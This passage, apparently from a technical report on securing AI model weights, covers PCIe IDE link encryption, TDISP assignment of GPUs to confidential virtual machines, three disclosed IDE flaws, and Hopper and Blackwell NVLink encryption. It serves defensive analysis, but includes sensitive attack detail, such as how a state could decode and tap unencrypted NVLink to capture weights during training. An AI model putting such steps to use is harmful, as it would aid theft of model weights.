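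PCIe 6.0 has an option of this second kind, called partial header encryption. *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (Chhabriya, 2024) lists its four settings, which hide address bits 2 through 17, 25, 33 or 41. An eavesdropper can then tell only which 256 KB, 64 MB, 16 GB or 4 TB region a packet is going to. The settings also hide the fields that show which bytes at the beginning and end of a transfer are in use.

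With partial header encryption, a switch must still be able to read enough of the address to tell its devices apart, so the strongest setting works only if those devices have widely separated addresses. Packet length and timing stay visible at every setting, so the encryption wouldn't conceal the size of a model.

### One hop or the whole path

Servers often put a PCIe switch between a processor and several devices. A packet going to a GPU behind such a switch makes two hops, first from the processor's PCIe port (the root port) to the switch and then from the switch to the GPU. IDE can protect the packet in two ways.

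Link IDE encrypts each hop separately. The switch decrypts every packet and re-encrypts it under different keys before passing it on. A recorder on either hop captures only ciphertext in the data field. But the weights are in plaintext inside the switch, so the switch has to be within the trust boundary.

Selective IDE uses one set of keys from the root port to the GPU. The switch reads the header and forwards the packet without decrypting it. Since the switch has no keys, an attacker who controls it can copy the ciphertext but can't read the weights, as Solomon explains in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (2023). Selective IDE is therefore the better choice for a GPU behind a switch.

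Link IDE is useful when the GPU connects directly to the processor. If a technician secretly inserts a switch between them, the root port is connected to the wrong device and the set-up fails, according to Solomon.

Selective IDE also depends on careful configuration of the root port. Registers in the root port list the GPU's address ranges and its range of device identifiers. The root port encrypts packets that match, while other packets may travel in plaintext. If an untrusted hypervisor could edit these registers, it could leave out the addresses that receive the weights, and the weights might then be sent unencrypted. *ACAI* (2023), a research design for confidential computing with accelerators on Arm processors, therefore gives only a trusted monitor access to the root port's settings.

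Switches still route selective packets by address, so a wrong routing setting can send a packet to a port that has no key for it. Harriman notes that the resulting error looks the same as an attack and usually stops the protected workload.

A stream is an encrypted connection between two ports. A port can have up to eight link streams and 256 selective streams, according to *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (Goncalves, 2023). Harriman's application includes a selective stream between two devices under the same switch, which would allow a GPU and a network card to exchange encrypted packets directly. Code that Intel wrote for Linux in 2024 and 2025 sets up streams only between a device and its root port.

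### Setting up the keys

The software that sets up a stream first opens an encrypted SPDM session with the device, as in NVIDIA's CC mode. It then sends the device the packet keys through that session, whereas in CC mode the two ends derive their keys from a shared secret. It also programs the same keys into the root port, then turns on encryption at both ends.

According to SemiWiki's summary of a Siemens white paper, the messages reach the device through a mailbox in its configuration registers that takes four bytes at a time. That is slow, but the software only has to send a few keys. The hypervisor can safely carry the encrypted messages as long as it never holds the keys. In *ACAI*, the trusted monitor creates new keys each time it attaches an accelerator to a protected virtual machine.

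IDE divides a stream into sub-streams for three kinds of packet:

- Posted requests, mostly writes to memory, which get no reply.
- Non-posted requests, such as reads, which need a reply.
- Completions, the replies, which carry any data that the request asked for.

A GPU fetches weights from host memory by sending non-posted requests, and the weights come back in completions. It writes results to host memory using posted requests.

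Each of a stream's three sub-streams has a separate key for each direction, so a stream needs six keys. The hardware can hold two such sets, or 12 keys. The K bit in the IDE prefix shows which set the sender used. To replace the keys, the software loads a new set while the old one is still in use, and the sender then flips the K bit. Goncalves notes that the old set becomes invalid after the change and needs new keys before the next change.

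This arrangement allows key rotation while data is moving. Synopsys, which sells IDE circuit designs, advertises it as a feature of its product.

### Counters and packet order

IDE doesn't send a nonce with each packet. Both ends keep a counter and use it to build the nonce, so they must process packets in the same order. Makaram and Harriman give the layout of the 96-bit nonce for CXL's memory traffic: 64 bits for the counter, four to identify the sub-stream, and zeros for the rest.

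A full-speed PCIe 5.0 link carries about 213 million packets per second if each has 256 bytes of data and its own tag. If IDE uses a counter of the same size as CXL's, its nonces would last about 2,700 years at that rate.

PCIe normally lets some packets overtake others to avoid deadlock, which complicates encryption. For example, a completion can pass a read request that is waiting for space. If both used the same counter, the receiver would try to decrypt them with the wrong nonces. *Securing Platform Link with Encryption*, an Intel patent application (Harriman, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), describes the solution, in which each kind of packet has its own key and counter and the hardware keeps packets of the same kind in order.

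Separate counters create a weakness that an attacker could exploit by delaying packets. Suppose a GPU writes three blocks of results to host memory and then answers a status request with "finished". Under PCIe's ordering rules, the answer must not overtake the writes. An attacker with a device on the link holds back the third write and lets the answer through. The answer has a valid tag, and no counter is wrong yet because the third write could still arrive. The host would then read old data in place of the third block.

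To prevent this, the IDE prefix of a completion or non-posted request includes a count of posted requests. The patent document *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect* describes such a counter, which gives how many were sent since the last completion or non-posted request. In the example, the answer carries a count of three, but the receiver has seen only two writes, so it reports an error.

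Any such error, or a tag that doesn't match, puts the stream into an insecure state and invalidates its keys, as Soni explains in *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices* (2021). Software has to load new keys before the stream can work again. Intel's Linux code treats this like a lost link.

### The cost in bandwidth

Without IDE, a packet with 256 bytes of data takes 280 bytes on the link. IDE adds a prefix and a tag, which bring this to 296 bytes. To save space, two, four or eight packets in a sub-stream can share one tag, which the sender attaches to the last packet. Every packet still needs its own prefix.

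With $P$ bytes of data per packet and $n$ packets per tag, the fraction of bandwidth lost to IDE is

$$1-\frac{24+P}{24+P+4+12/n}$$

The table applies this to packets with 256 bytes of data. The last column scales down the 55.7 GB/s that Verma and Drean measured for an unencrypted copy to a Blackwell GPU.

| | Average bytes per packet | Bandwidth lost to IDE | Estimated copy speed |
|---|---|---|---|
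| No IDE | 280 | none | 55.7 GB/s (measured) |
| One tag per packet | 296 | 5.4% | 52.7 GB/s |
| One tag per two packets | 290 | 3.4% | 53.8 GB/s |
| One tag per four packets | 287 | 2.4% | 54.3 GB/s |
| One tag per eight packets | 285.5 | 1.9% | 54.6 GB/s |

These figures are for memory writes. Completions have a header four bytes shorter, which barely changes them. The calculation leaves out IDE's optional checksum for catching faults inside the encryption circuits.

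The measured speed fits the assumed packet size fairly well. The link's raw rate is 64 GB/s. According to Intel's *AN 690* (2017), it sends two extra bits with every 128, which leaves 63 GB/s. If 256 of every 280 bytes are data, the limit is 57.6 GB/s. Control packets could account for much of the gap between that limit and the measured speed.

Packet size affects IDE overhead more than tag sharing does. With one tag per packet, the overhead is 2.9% for packets carrying 512 bytes of data and 15.4% for packets carrying 64 bytes.

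Support for tag sharing is also optional. A device listing on Patchwork, a site where developers review changes to Linux and related software, shows a PCIe 5.0-speed device that supports IDE with one selective stream. The device can't share tags or encrypt part of the header, and its packets could carry up to 512 bytes in the configuration shown.

Even at one tag per packet, the estimated 52.7 GB/s is about five times what Asad and Grunseid measured for a single context in CC mode on a B200, and well above the 34.2 GB/s that Yin and Wang reached with many contexts on a B300. These estimates assume that the encryption circuits keep up with the link, and nobody has published a measurement of a GPU using IDE to check them against.

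### The cost in time

Published figures for IDE's latency are also missing. *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL?* (Ying, 2021) states that IDE adds latency but gives no number, and Makaram and Harriman say only that the effect is low for CXL.

The encryption itself should add very little latency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that AES-GCM hardware can compute the keystream before it receives the data. IDE takes each nonce from a counter, so the circuit can have the keystream ready when a packet arrives and then only has to XOR the two.

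Checking the tag takes longer because the receiver needs the whole packet first. A 296-byte packet takes 4.7 nanoseconds to arrive at 63 GB/s. If eight packets share a tag, the receiver has to wait another 32 nanoseconds after the first one arrives before it can check any of them.

Designers can choose between two modes for checking CXL memory traffic. One mode holds data back until the receiver has checked its integrity tag, and each tag covers only five units of traffic. The other passes data on immediately and uses one tag for every 128 units. This reduces delay and uses less bandwidth, but the device may act on altered data before it detects the tampering.

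These delays should matter little for large copies of weights. A copy in CC mode already has a fixed overhead of about 30 µs, so IDE would have to add about 300 ns to increase that overhead by even 1%.

### Three flaws in the specification

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps companies disclose security flaws, published *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (VU#404544). It describes three flaws that four Intel employees found in the rules for IDE. Each flaw lets an attacker misuse packets that the sender itself encrypted.

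Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612) comes from a missing check at the receiving port. An attacker on the link can reorder or replay packets without detection, so the receiver may use old data. IDE's counters are supposed to prevent this, but the specification didn't give enough guidance on packet order.

In Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613), an attacker can get a late reply accepted as the answer to a newer request. Each read request has an identifying number, which PCIe calls a tag (unrelated to the authentication tag), and the reply carries the same number. If no reply comes in time, the requester gives up and may reuse the number for a new request, which the old reply then matches.

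Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) can occur when a device moves from one user to another. If the hardware doesn't clear old packets and change the keys properly, a delayed write from the previous user can take effect after the new user has started work.

AES-GCM lets a receiver check that a packet came from someone with the key and wasn't altered, but not that a reply belongs to the current request or that a write belongs to the current user. IDE relies on counters, request numbers and key changes for those two checks, and the gaps were in these mechanisms.

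The advisories are inconsistent about whether the flaws also compromise confidentiality. CERT/CC's impact summary mentions only integrity, but its detailed description says that the late-reply and late-write flaws could both compromise confidentiality, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) uses the same wording. This is plausible, since data delivered to the wrong user is exposed to that user. Nothing in the advisories suggests that an eavesdropper could recover the keys or decrypt recorded weights.

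All three flaws score 3.0 out of 10 for severity on one common scale and 1.8 on its successor. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface. But IDE is meant to stop attackers with that access, so the low scores shouldn't reassure someone relying on it. Intel (2025) describes the attacker as someone with privileged control of system software, which would include a dishonest cloud operator.

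CERT/CC tells manufacturers to apply Erratum #1 of the PCIe 6.0 specification and updated test procedures. It doesn't reproduce the new rules, but judging from the flaws it describes, they presumably require stricter checks on packet order, safer reuse of request numbers after a timeout, and clearing and rekeying a stream when a device is reassigned. PCI-SIG has also drafted a change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, which manufacturers can apply to PCIe 5.0 systems too.

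The vendors' positions in the December 2025 notices were as follows.

| Vendor | Status | Products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Affected | Xeon 6 with P-cores; Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B | Guidance for each flaw; a TDX update as extra protection against late writes |
| AMD | Affected | EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005, which "may be impacted" | Waiting for details from PCI-SIG |
| NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight | Not affected | None | No statement |
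| 19 others, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Unknown | None listed | No statement |

None of these notices listed a product as fixed. CERT/CC expected fixes to come as firmware and hardware updates. It warned that operating systems and applications might not detect an attack, because IDE works below them.

Both ends of an IDE stream must support it, and in many servers with NVIDIA GPUs, one end is the GPU and the other is an Intel or AMD processor. An operator who wants to use IDE should therefore check the processor's firmware as well as the GPU's.

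### Which virtual machine gets the GPU

IDE protects packets between two ports regardless of which virtual machine is using the device. If the hypervisor reassigns a GPU from one customer's CVM to another virtual machine, IDE can encrypt the new traffic just as well. The T bit in the prefix marks packets from a trusted environment, but it doesn't establish which CVM owns the GPU.

IDE also does not allow a GPU to read a CVM's private memory. Software would still have to encrypt the weights for the bounce buffer, and IDE would encrypt them again on the link. To remove the bounce buffer, the processor and the GPU also need a secure way to establish that the GPU belongs to a particular CVM, which PCI-SIG's companion standard, TDISP, is meant to provide.

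## Assigning a GPU to a confidential virtual machine (TDISP)

A CVM keeps the host's software out of its memory, but that software still sets up every device in the server. The hypervisor chooses which GPU the CVM gets, where the GPU's control registers appear in the address space and which parts of memory the GPU can reach. A malicious hypervisor could supply a fake GPU, or a real one whose settings it changes later. Intel's and AMD's processors therefore treat every PCIe device as untrusted by default and let it reach only the memory that a CVM shares with the outside, which is why CC mode needs a bounce buffer.

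The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM check a device and then give it access to private memory. A CVM is a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area for running software. Solomon reported in January 2023 that PCI-SIG had recently added TDISP to the PCIe standard as an option, after almost two years of work.

### The parties

Intel (2025), in its specification for TDX Connect, the company's version of TDISP, describes how the work is divided.

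| Party | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CVM | On the host processor | Checks the GPU and accepts or rejects it |
| TEE security manager (TSM) | In a protected part of the host processor | Sets up the encryption keys, controls the address tables and sends commands to the GPU |
| Device security manager (DSM) | Inside the GPU | Locks the GPU's settings, watches for changes and reports on them |
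| Hypervisor | On the host processor | Assigns the GPU and carries messages, but is untrusted |

On AMD processors, the TSM is firmware on a separate coprocessor, while on Intel and Arm it is software that runs in a protected mode of the main processor, according to Williams's summary of changes to Linux, *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*.

Linux on the host could in principle set up link encryption without a TSM, but the CVM couldn't rely on keys chosen by the host's operating system, which is outside its trust boundary. Williams gives this as the reason for using a TSM, which the CVM can later ask to vouch for the device. He adds that only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port.

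TDISP assigns devices in units called device interfaces. An interface can be a whole GPU or a virtual function, which is a slice of a device that software sees as a separate device. The part of the device that manages the slices must not be able to weaken their security. The first version of Intel's specification (Intel, 2023) supports assigning both whole devices and virtual functions, which is useful because large models generally need whole GPUs.

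### From unlocked to running

The DSM keeps each interface in one of four states.

| State | How the GPU enters it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | By default, or after a stop command | The hypervisor can change settings, and the GPU must not hold confidential data |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | After a lock command | The settings are frozen while the CVM inspects them |
| RUN | After the CVM accepts the GPU | The CVM and GPU can exchange private data |
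| ERROR | After a security violation | The GPU must not reveal the CVM's data |

In the unlocked and error states, the GPU also rejects memory requests from the CVM.

Assigning a GPU takes the following steps:

1. The hypervisor configures the GPU. The TSM opens an encrypted SPDM session with the DSM and sets up a selective IDE stream.
2. The hypervisor asks the TSM to lock the GPU. The TSM sends LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the DSM checks the settings, freezes them and replies with a random number.
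3. The CVM collects the GPU's certificates and firmware measurements. It also gets an interface report, which the TSM requests from the DSM with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT. The hypervisor delivers this evidence, but the TSM makes sure that it can't alter it unnoticed.
4. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the TSM opens access to private memory and sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST with the random number from step 2. The DSM checks the number and moves the GPU to the RUN state.

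The certificates and measurements show only that the GPU is genuine and which firmware it is running. The interface report shows how the hypervisor has configured the GPU. It lists the address ranges through which the CVM can reach the GPU's registers and memory, and which of them are for private use.

A device may also have ranges that TDISP doesn't protect. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of proposed Linux changes from AMD, mentions a test device whose main function has no private registers. Software in the CVM therefore has to use the report to decide where it can safely write secrets. With the proposed changes, Linux maps the ranges in the report as encrypted.

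The CVM reads the report after the lock because otherwise the hypervisor could show it safe settings and then change them. The hypervisor might still try to get the GPU unlocked, changed and locked again after the CVM has read the report. The second lock would produce a new random number, so the start command with the old number would fail.

When the CVM has finished with the GPU, the TSM sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The DSM must then halt the GPU's transfers and complete or discard every packet still in transit. The delayed-write flaw that CERT/CC described arises when this clean-up is incomplete.

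### What forces an error

TDISP has both an error message and an error state. The DSM sends the message, TDISP_ERROR, in reply to a command it can't carry out. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists as causes a wrong random number, incompatible protocol versions and an insecure IDE stream.

The GPU enters the ERROR state when somebody changes a locked setting or when the DSM detects another security violation. Two of the locked settings are bits in the GPU's PCIe command register. One lets the GPU start transfers to and from memory, and the other makes it respond at its assigned addresses. Solomon also includes device-specific registers among the locked settings, such as those that control memory mapping, caching and direct transfers.

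One of Kardashevskiy's patches stops Linux from writing to the command register needlessly, presumably because even an otherwise harmless write could put a working device into the error state.

A malicious hypervisor can also trigger an error by turning off one of those switches during a training run. The developers would lose any training done since the last saved copy of the model, but the hypervisor wouldn't learn the weights. TDISP isn't designed to guarantee that a GPU stays available.

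### A hypervisor that moves the GPU's registers

The hardest case is a hypervisor that behaves properly until the CVM has accepted the GPU and then redirects the CVM's traffic. Suppose the GPU's registers occupy pages 500 to 515 of the server's address space and appear to the CVM as its pages 80 to 95. The CVM's driver is about to write a secret to page 80.

The hypervisor could move the GPU's registers to page 700 and put a device of its own at page 500. To move the registers, it has to change the GPU's base address, which is a locked setting. The DSM detects the change and moves the GPU to the ERROR state.

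Alternatively, the hypervisor could leave the GPU alone and change the processor's address tables so that the CVM's page 80 maps to page 900, an ordinary page of memory that the hypervisor can read. The DSM can't detect this because nothing on the GPU has changed, so the TSM has to defend against it. On Intel processors, the TSM controls the mapping of a GPU's private registers, and the hypervisor can only request changes. Proposed code for Arm processors in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coco/TSM* (April 2026) checks the mappings against the address ranges in the interface report.

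The hypervisor might instead reprogram a PCIe switch to send packets for page 500 to a different device. That device wouldn't have the IDE keys, so it could neither decrypt the secret nor forge a valid reply.

TDISP standardises the GPU's side of this defence but leaves the processor's side to its manufacturer. A GPU that follows the standard is therefore safe from remapping only if the TSM also works correctly.

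### Direct transfers to private memory

Transfers from a device to host memory pass through the processor's IOMMU (input–output memory management unit). The IOMMU translates the device's addresses into physical memory addresses and blocks requests for memory the device isn't allowed to reach. The hypervisor normally fills in the IOMMU's tables, so it could direct a GPU to any host memory.

Intel's design adds a separate set of tables for trusted devices, which only the TSM can change. The TSM also takes control of the root port's security registers, so the hypervisor can't exclude addresses from encryption. In a change to Linux, Williams (2025) describes binding a device to a CVM as associating the device with private registers and a private set of IOMMU tables.

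With these parts in place, the GPU can fetch a block of weights as follows:

1. The driver in the CVM gives the GPU the address of the weights in private memory.
2. The GPU sends a read request. Its IDE circuit adds a tag and sets the T bit, which marks the request as coming from a trusted interface.
3. The root port checks the tag. Because the T bit is set, the IOMMU looks up the address in the trusted tables and finds that this GPU may read the page.
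4. The processor decrypts the weights as it reads them from the CVM's memory, and the root port encrypts them again with the IDE key.
5. The GPU's IDE circuit decrypts them, and the GPU writes them to HBM.

Without IDE, another device on the link could pose as the GPU and send its own requests, and without the trusted tables, the hypervisor could direct a genuine request to the wrong memory. TDISP connects these two protections by establishing that the GPU at the other end of the encrypted stream is the one the CVM has checked.

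With TDISP, the GPU can read private memory and hardware encrypts everything sent over the link, so no bounce buffer is necessary. In CC mode without TDISP, the data crosses the processor's memory system three times instead of once, because a CPU core has to read it and write out ciphertext for the GPU to fetch.

Direct access could also speed up small transfers and GPU program launches, where CC mode's fixed delays matter more than cipher speed. The driver could keep its command queues in private memory, so it wouldn't have to encrypt each command in software. The hypervisor would also no longer see the queue pointers that Gu and colleagues found exposed in shared memory. These benefits depend on how NVIDIA writes its driver, and nobody seems to have measured them.

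TDISP is faster than a bounce buffer, but it requires the CVM to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, a GPU with compromised firmware can misuse the data that the CVM sends it, but it can't read the rest of the CVM's memory. Under TDISP, it can read or change any private memory that the trusted tables allow it to access. The CVM therefore has to accept a GPU explicitly before the GPU becomes trusted. If an operator skips the checks and accepts every device, the CVM may be less secure than it would be with a bounce buffer.

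### Where deployment stands

Using TDISP with a GPU requires a processor, hypervisor and guest operating system that support it, and a GPU with the right firmware and driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch on the path must be able to pass IDE packets through. By late 2026 suitable processors were available, but most of the Linux code was still a proposal when its developers last posted it.

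For Linux 6.19, maintainers merged a shared framework for TSMs and AMD's code for link encryption. The commands for binding a device to a CVM were only a skeleton. Williams expected code for the other processors to follow in the next version.

Kardashevskiy lists four phases of work for AMD's technology, which AMD calls SEV-TIO:

1. Encrypt the PCIe link.
2. Let the CVM lock and accept a device and read its interface report.
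3. Enable private register access and direct transfers, which requires changes to Linux's hypervisor.
4. Let the CVM check the device's certificates and measurements.

The code in Linux 6.19 covers the first phase. Kardashevskiy posted code for the second in February 2026, including a change that stops Linux from forcing TDISP devices to use a bounce buffer. AMD published the host's part separately, in its own copy of Linux. Under this plan, a CVM could accept a GPU before it could check whether the GPU was genuine, which is enough for testing but not for protecting weights.

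Intel has worked on this for longer, having disclosed TDX Connect in early 2023. It later announced hardware support in many Xeon 6 processors. In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, Intel employee AnandP wrote that operating systems and devices would probably be ready later in 2025.

The Linux work took longer than that. In May 2025, Xu asked for comments on *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*, code to manage the whole process of assigning a device. Ten months later, Xu (2026) proposed *PCI/TSM*, a much smaller piece that handled only link encryption on Intel processors. It was meant for Linux 7.1, which Xu called a "quite aggressive" target. In May 2026, maintainers merged *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) into their development branch for TDX. It gives Linux a virtual device for communicating with Intel's TSM but doesn't assign any real devices.

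Intel was also still revising the interface between the TSM and other software. In September 2026, it listed a new specification for a simplified TDX Connect among its drafts for public comment. Intel still seems committed to TDX, since it announced in October that it would drop its older SGX technology after the next generation of Xeon processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

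Arm's equivalent, part of its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), appears to be the furthest behind. Kumar K.V's first proposal, *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* (July 2025), was based on an alpha version of Arm's specification. The April 2026 code for the CVM's side was a fourth draft and still a request for comments, but it checks the device's certificates and measurements before enabling direct transfers.

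In NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur are inconsistent about whether Blackwell GPUs can already use TDISP and IDE. When describing CC mode, they present the two as an alternative to the bounce buffer for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor and "supported firmware and driver releases". Near the end, they describe the same option as a future one, and they don't name any release that supports it. The most likely reading is that Blackwell's hardware supports it but the software wasn't ready.

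Benchmarks from 2026 are consistent with that interpretation. Asad and Grunseid tested a B200, and Yin and Wang tested a B300, both using bounce buffers with Intel's TDX. Intel's April 2026 study of confidential AI also used a bounce buffer, but with the older H100.

| Technology | Announced or specified | Merged into Linux | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | Hardware support in many Xeon 6 processors | Virtual device for the TSM, in a development branch (May 2026) | Link encryption (March 2026); device assignment (May 2025) |
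| AMD SEV-TIO | Published specification | Link encryption (Linux 6.19) | Locking and accepting devices (February 2026) |
| Arm CCA | Alpha specification (2025) | Shared framework only | Device assignment (July 2025); locking and accepting devices (April 2026) |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Future option (August 2025) | Not applicable, as NVIDIA supplies its own driver | None |

Code merged into Linux can take years to reach production servers, many of which run older long-term support versions. *PCIe Security*, a community guide for driver developers, is written for one such version, 6.6, which supports neither IDE nor TDISP. A cloud company can move faster by maintaining its own hypervisor and devices, as Microsoft does.

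### The only published speed is for a network device

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP on Intel's Xeon 6 processors with Azure Boost, its own hardware for handling network and storage traffic. The CVM's network traffic ran at up to 400 gigabits per second without a bounce buffer, according to Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*. Microsoft called this an industry first but did not say when customers could use it.

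That speed equals 50 GB/s, about five times what a B200 reaches through the bounce buffer with one context, and close to the 52.7 GB/s estimated from packet sizes for a GPU with IDE. Microsoft didn't publish a result with encryption off, so the demonstration doesn't show how much TDISP and IDE reduce speed. A network device also moves data in a different pattern from a GPU.

No one seems to have published measurements of a GPU or other AI accelerator using TDISP or IDE. If a GPU reached 52.7 GB/s, the 59 GiB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B would cross the link in 1.2 seconds. Yin and Wang's fastest load through the bounce buffer took 8.4 seconds, although that time includes work other than encryption.

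### What TDISP leaves out

Attestation identifies the GPU's firmware but can't show that the firmware is free of bugs. TDISP also leaves the weights in plaintext in HBM.

TDISP also does not cover some connections between a processor and a GPU. TDISP and IDE are PCIe standards, but in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin racks the fastest route from the host processor to a GPU is a proprietary chip-to-chip link, which NVIDIA has to protect by other means.

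TDISP's largest omission is NVLink. A CVM with eight GPUs would lock, check and accept each one separately, which would secure eight PCIe paths to the host. Traffic between the GPUs travels over NVLink and doesn't pass through the root ports, the IOMMU or the IDE circuits. Nertney and Mandakolathur therefore treat NVLink encryption as a separate feature, which Blackwell has and Hopper lacks. A Hopper server would send weights between its GPUs in plaintext even if its PCIe encryption were flawless.

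## NVLink encryption in Hopper and Blackwell systems

NVIDIA has designed three ways for the GPUs in one CVM to exchange data over NVLink. For Hopper, it first planned to encrypt the data in the GPUs' copy engines, but replaced that plan with Protected PCIe (PPCIe), which leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits on the links, a feature that Asad and Grunseid call NVLE.

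| Design | GPUs | What crosses NVLink | Where the data is in plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-engine encryption | Hopper | Ciphertext | GPU packages |
| Protected PCIe | Hopper | Plaintext | GPU packages, NVSwitch chips and the board traces between them |
| NVLE | Blackwell | Ciphertext | GPU packages; NVIDIA hasn't published whether the switches can decrypt |

### Encrypting with the copy engines

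A program on one GPU can normally write directly to another GPU's memory over NVLink. Hopper's confidential computing (CC) mode prevents this. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a copy of NVIDIA's slides, the compute cores can't read or write anything outside the GPU's protected memory, and a firewall on NVLink blocks other GPUs from accessing that memory. The copy engines can move data into and out of protected memory, but only with encryption on.

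NVIDIA's documentation for the PPCIe verifier, a program that checks a server's configuration, explains the original plan. The links and switches were outside the trust boundary, so a copy engine had to encrypt everything before it left one GPU, and another had to decrypt it on arrival. One step of an all-reduce would then go roughly like this:

1. The compute cores on GPU A finish a block of partial sums and leave it in protected memory.
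2. A copy engine on GPU A encrypts the block and sends the ciphertext over NVLink.
3. A copy engine on GPU B checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to protected memory.
4. The compute cores on GPU B add the block to their own numbers and prepare the next one.

Without encryption, a single program on the compute cores can do all of this and send each piece as soon as it is ready. With encryption, every block has to wait for a copy engine at each end. NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to the latency and constraints this adds, but it hasn't published any measurements.

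These delays could add up. Suppose the detour adds 10 µs to each step. A ring all-reduce among eight GPUs has 14 steps, so it would take 140 µs longer. A model with 80 layers and one all-reduce per layer would need an extra 11 ms for every token. If it normally produced 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 ms, its speed would fall by more than a third.

Training moves larger blocks, so bandwidth matters more than delay. In CC mode, the copy engines mainly encrypt PCIe traffic, which reaches 64 GB/s in each direction. If NVIDIA sized the encryption circuits for PCIe, they could handle only about a seventh of the 450 GB/s that a Hopper GPU can send over NVLink.

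NVIDIA dropped its plan to encrypt NVLink when it released PPCIe for general use, citing better performance in its announcement.

### Protected PCIe

PPCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips in a Hopper server to one CVM. The CVM and the GPUs still encrypt PCIe traffic and stage it in bounce buffers, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink. The trust boundary therefore grows to include the switches and the traces on the GPU baseboard, so attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

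Giving the whole baseboard to one customer removes the threat from other tenants, since nobody else's traffic passes through the switches. The hypervisor can't read the board's traces with software either. The remaining threat is an attacker who attaches a recorder to the board.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs. Programs have to use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective communication, and can't share GPU memory with one another through CUDA's usual mechanism. Profiling tools don't work either. One version of NCCL ran up to 10% slower in this mode until NVIDIA fixed it.

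A Hopper customer who wants every link encrypted has to use ordinary CC mode, with one GPU per CVM. An H100's 80 GB of memory can hold GPT-OSS-120B, which has 59 GiB of weights, but not Qwen3.5-397B, which needs about 397 GB at one byte per weight. Anyone serving a model that size on Hopper in a CVM has to leave NVLink traffic unencrypted.

### The argument for plaintext NVLink

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but gave three reasons why the attack would be difficult:

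- NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode it is probably much harder to find than PCIe equipment.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the recorder.
- The recorder might slow the link down or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

The reply also called PPCIe "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

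These are good reasons to expect that a dishonest technician with shop-bought tools would fail. But a state could buy its own Hopper server, send known data between the GPUs, such as long runs of zeros, and work out the format by comparing the signals with what it sent. The format is the same on every server, so a decoder that works on one would work on all of them. Nobody can replace the NVLink protocol on servers already in use, whereas an encryption key is different on each machine and its owner can replace it.

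The protocol is also becoming less exclusive, because NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme, the subject of *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), offers NVLink technology to companies that design their own chips. The programme doesn't make the details of Hopper's links public, but it means that more engineers know how NVLink works and that a state could steal that knowledge from more companies.

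Modifying the board is a bigger obstacle. According to NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the NVLink network, each H100 has 18 links, with four or five going to each of the four switches. Each link carries 25 GB/s in each direction. If the GPU spreads its data evenly, a tap on one link would capture about an eighteenth of it, so an attacker who wanted a whole model would have to tap all 18.

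However, a state could do this work before the server reached its owner, or swap the baseboard during a repair. Attestation probably wouldn't reveal the change, because it measures the chips' firmware and settings and can't inspect the copper connections between them.

The attacker wouldn't need to record for long. Suppose eight GPUs are training a model with 59 GiB (63 GB) of weights, and each stores a shard. To assemble the full model, each GPU receives the other seven shards, about 55 GB, which takes an eighth of a second at 450 GB/s. It also sends its own shard over the same links, so recording one GPU's links would capture all the weights. The GPUs repeat this exchange at every training step, and the weights change only slightly between steps, so an attacker who missed some packets could fill the gaps later.

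This also weakens the third reason. A sudden rise in link errors might look like an ordinary hardware fault, and by the time anyone investigated, the attacker could already have the weights.

The risk of weight theft is lower when GPUs serve a trained model using tensor parallelism, because the weights stay in HBM while intermediate results cross NVLink. A device recording the NVLink traffic would capture customers' data and the inputs and outputs of each layer. An attacker might be able to reconstruct the weights from these, but that would be much harder than copying them.

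A state that can open chips could attack the HBM instead of NVLink, but it would have to open a GPU package and keep it working. Plaintext NVLink is an easier target because it is exposed on the circuit board. The forum has therefore shown only that the attack is expensive, and it may still be worthwhile if a company's model is worth more than the attack costs.

NVIDIA doesn't promise protection at this level. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Their examples of basic attacks are recorders on PCIe and on the host's memory. They don't mention NVLink there or explain how they distinguish basic attacks from sophisticated ones.

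### Encryption circuits on Blackwell's links

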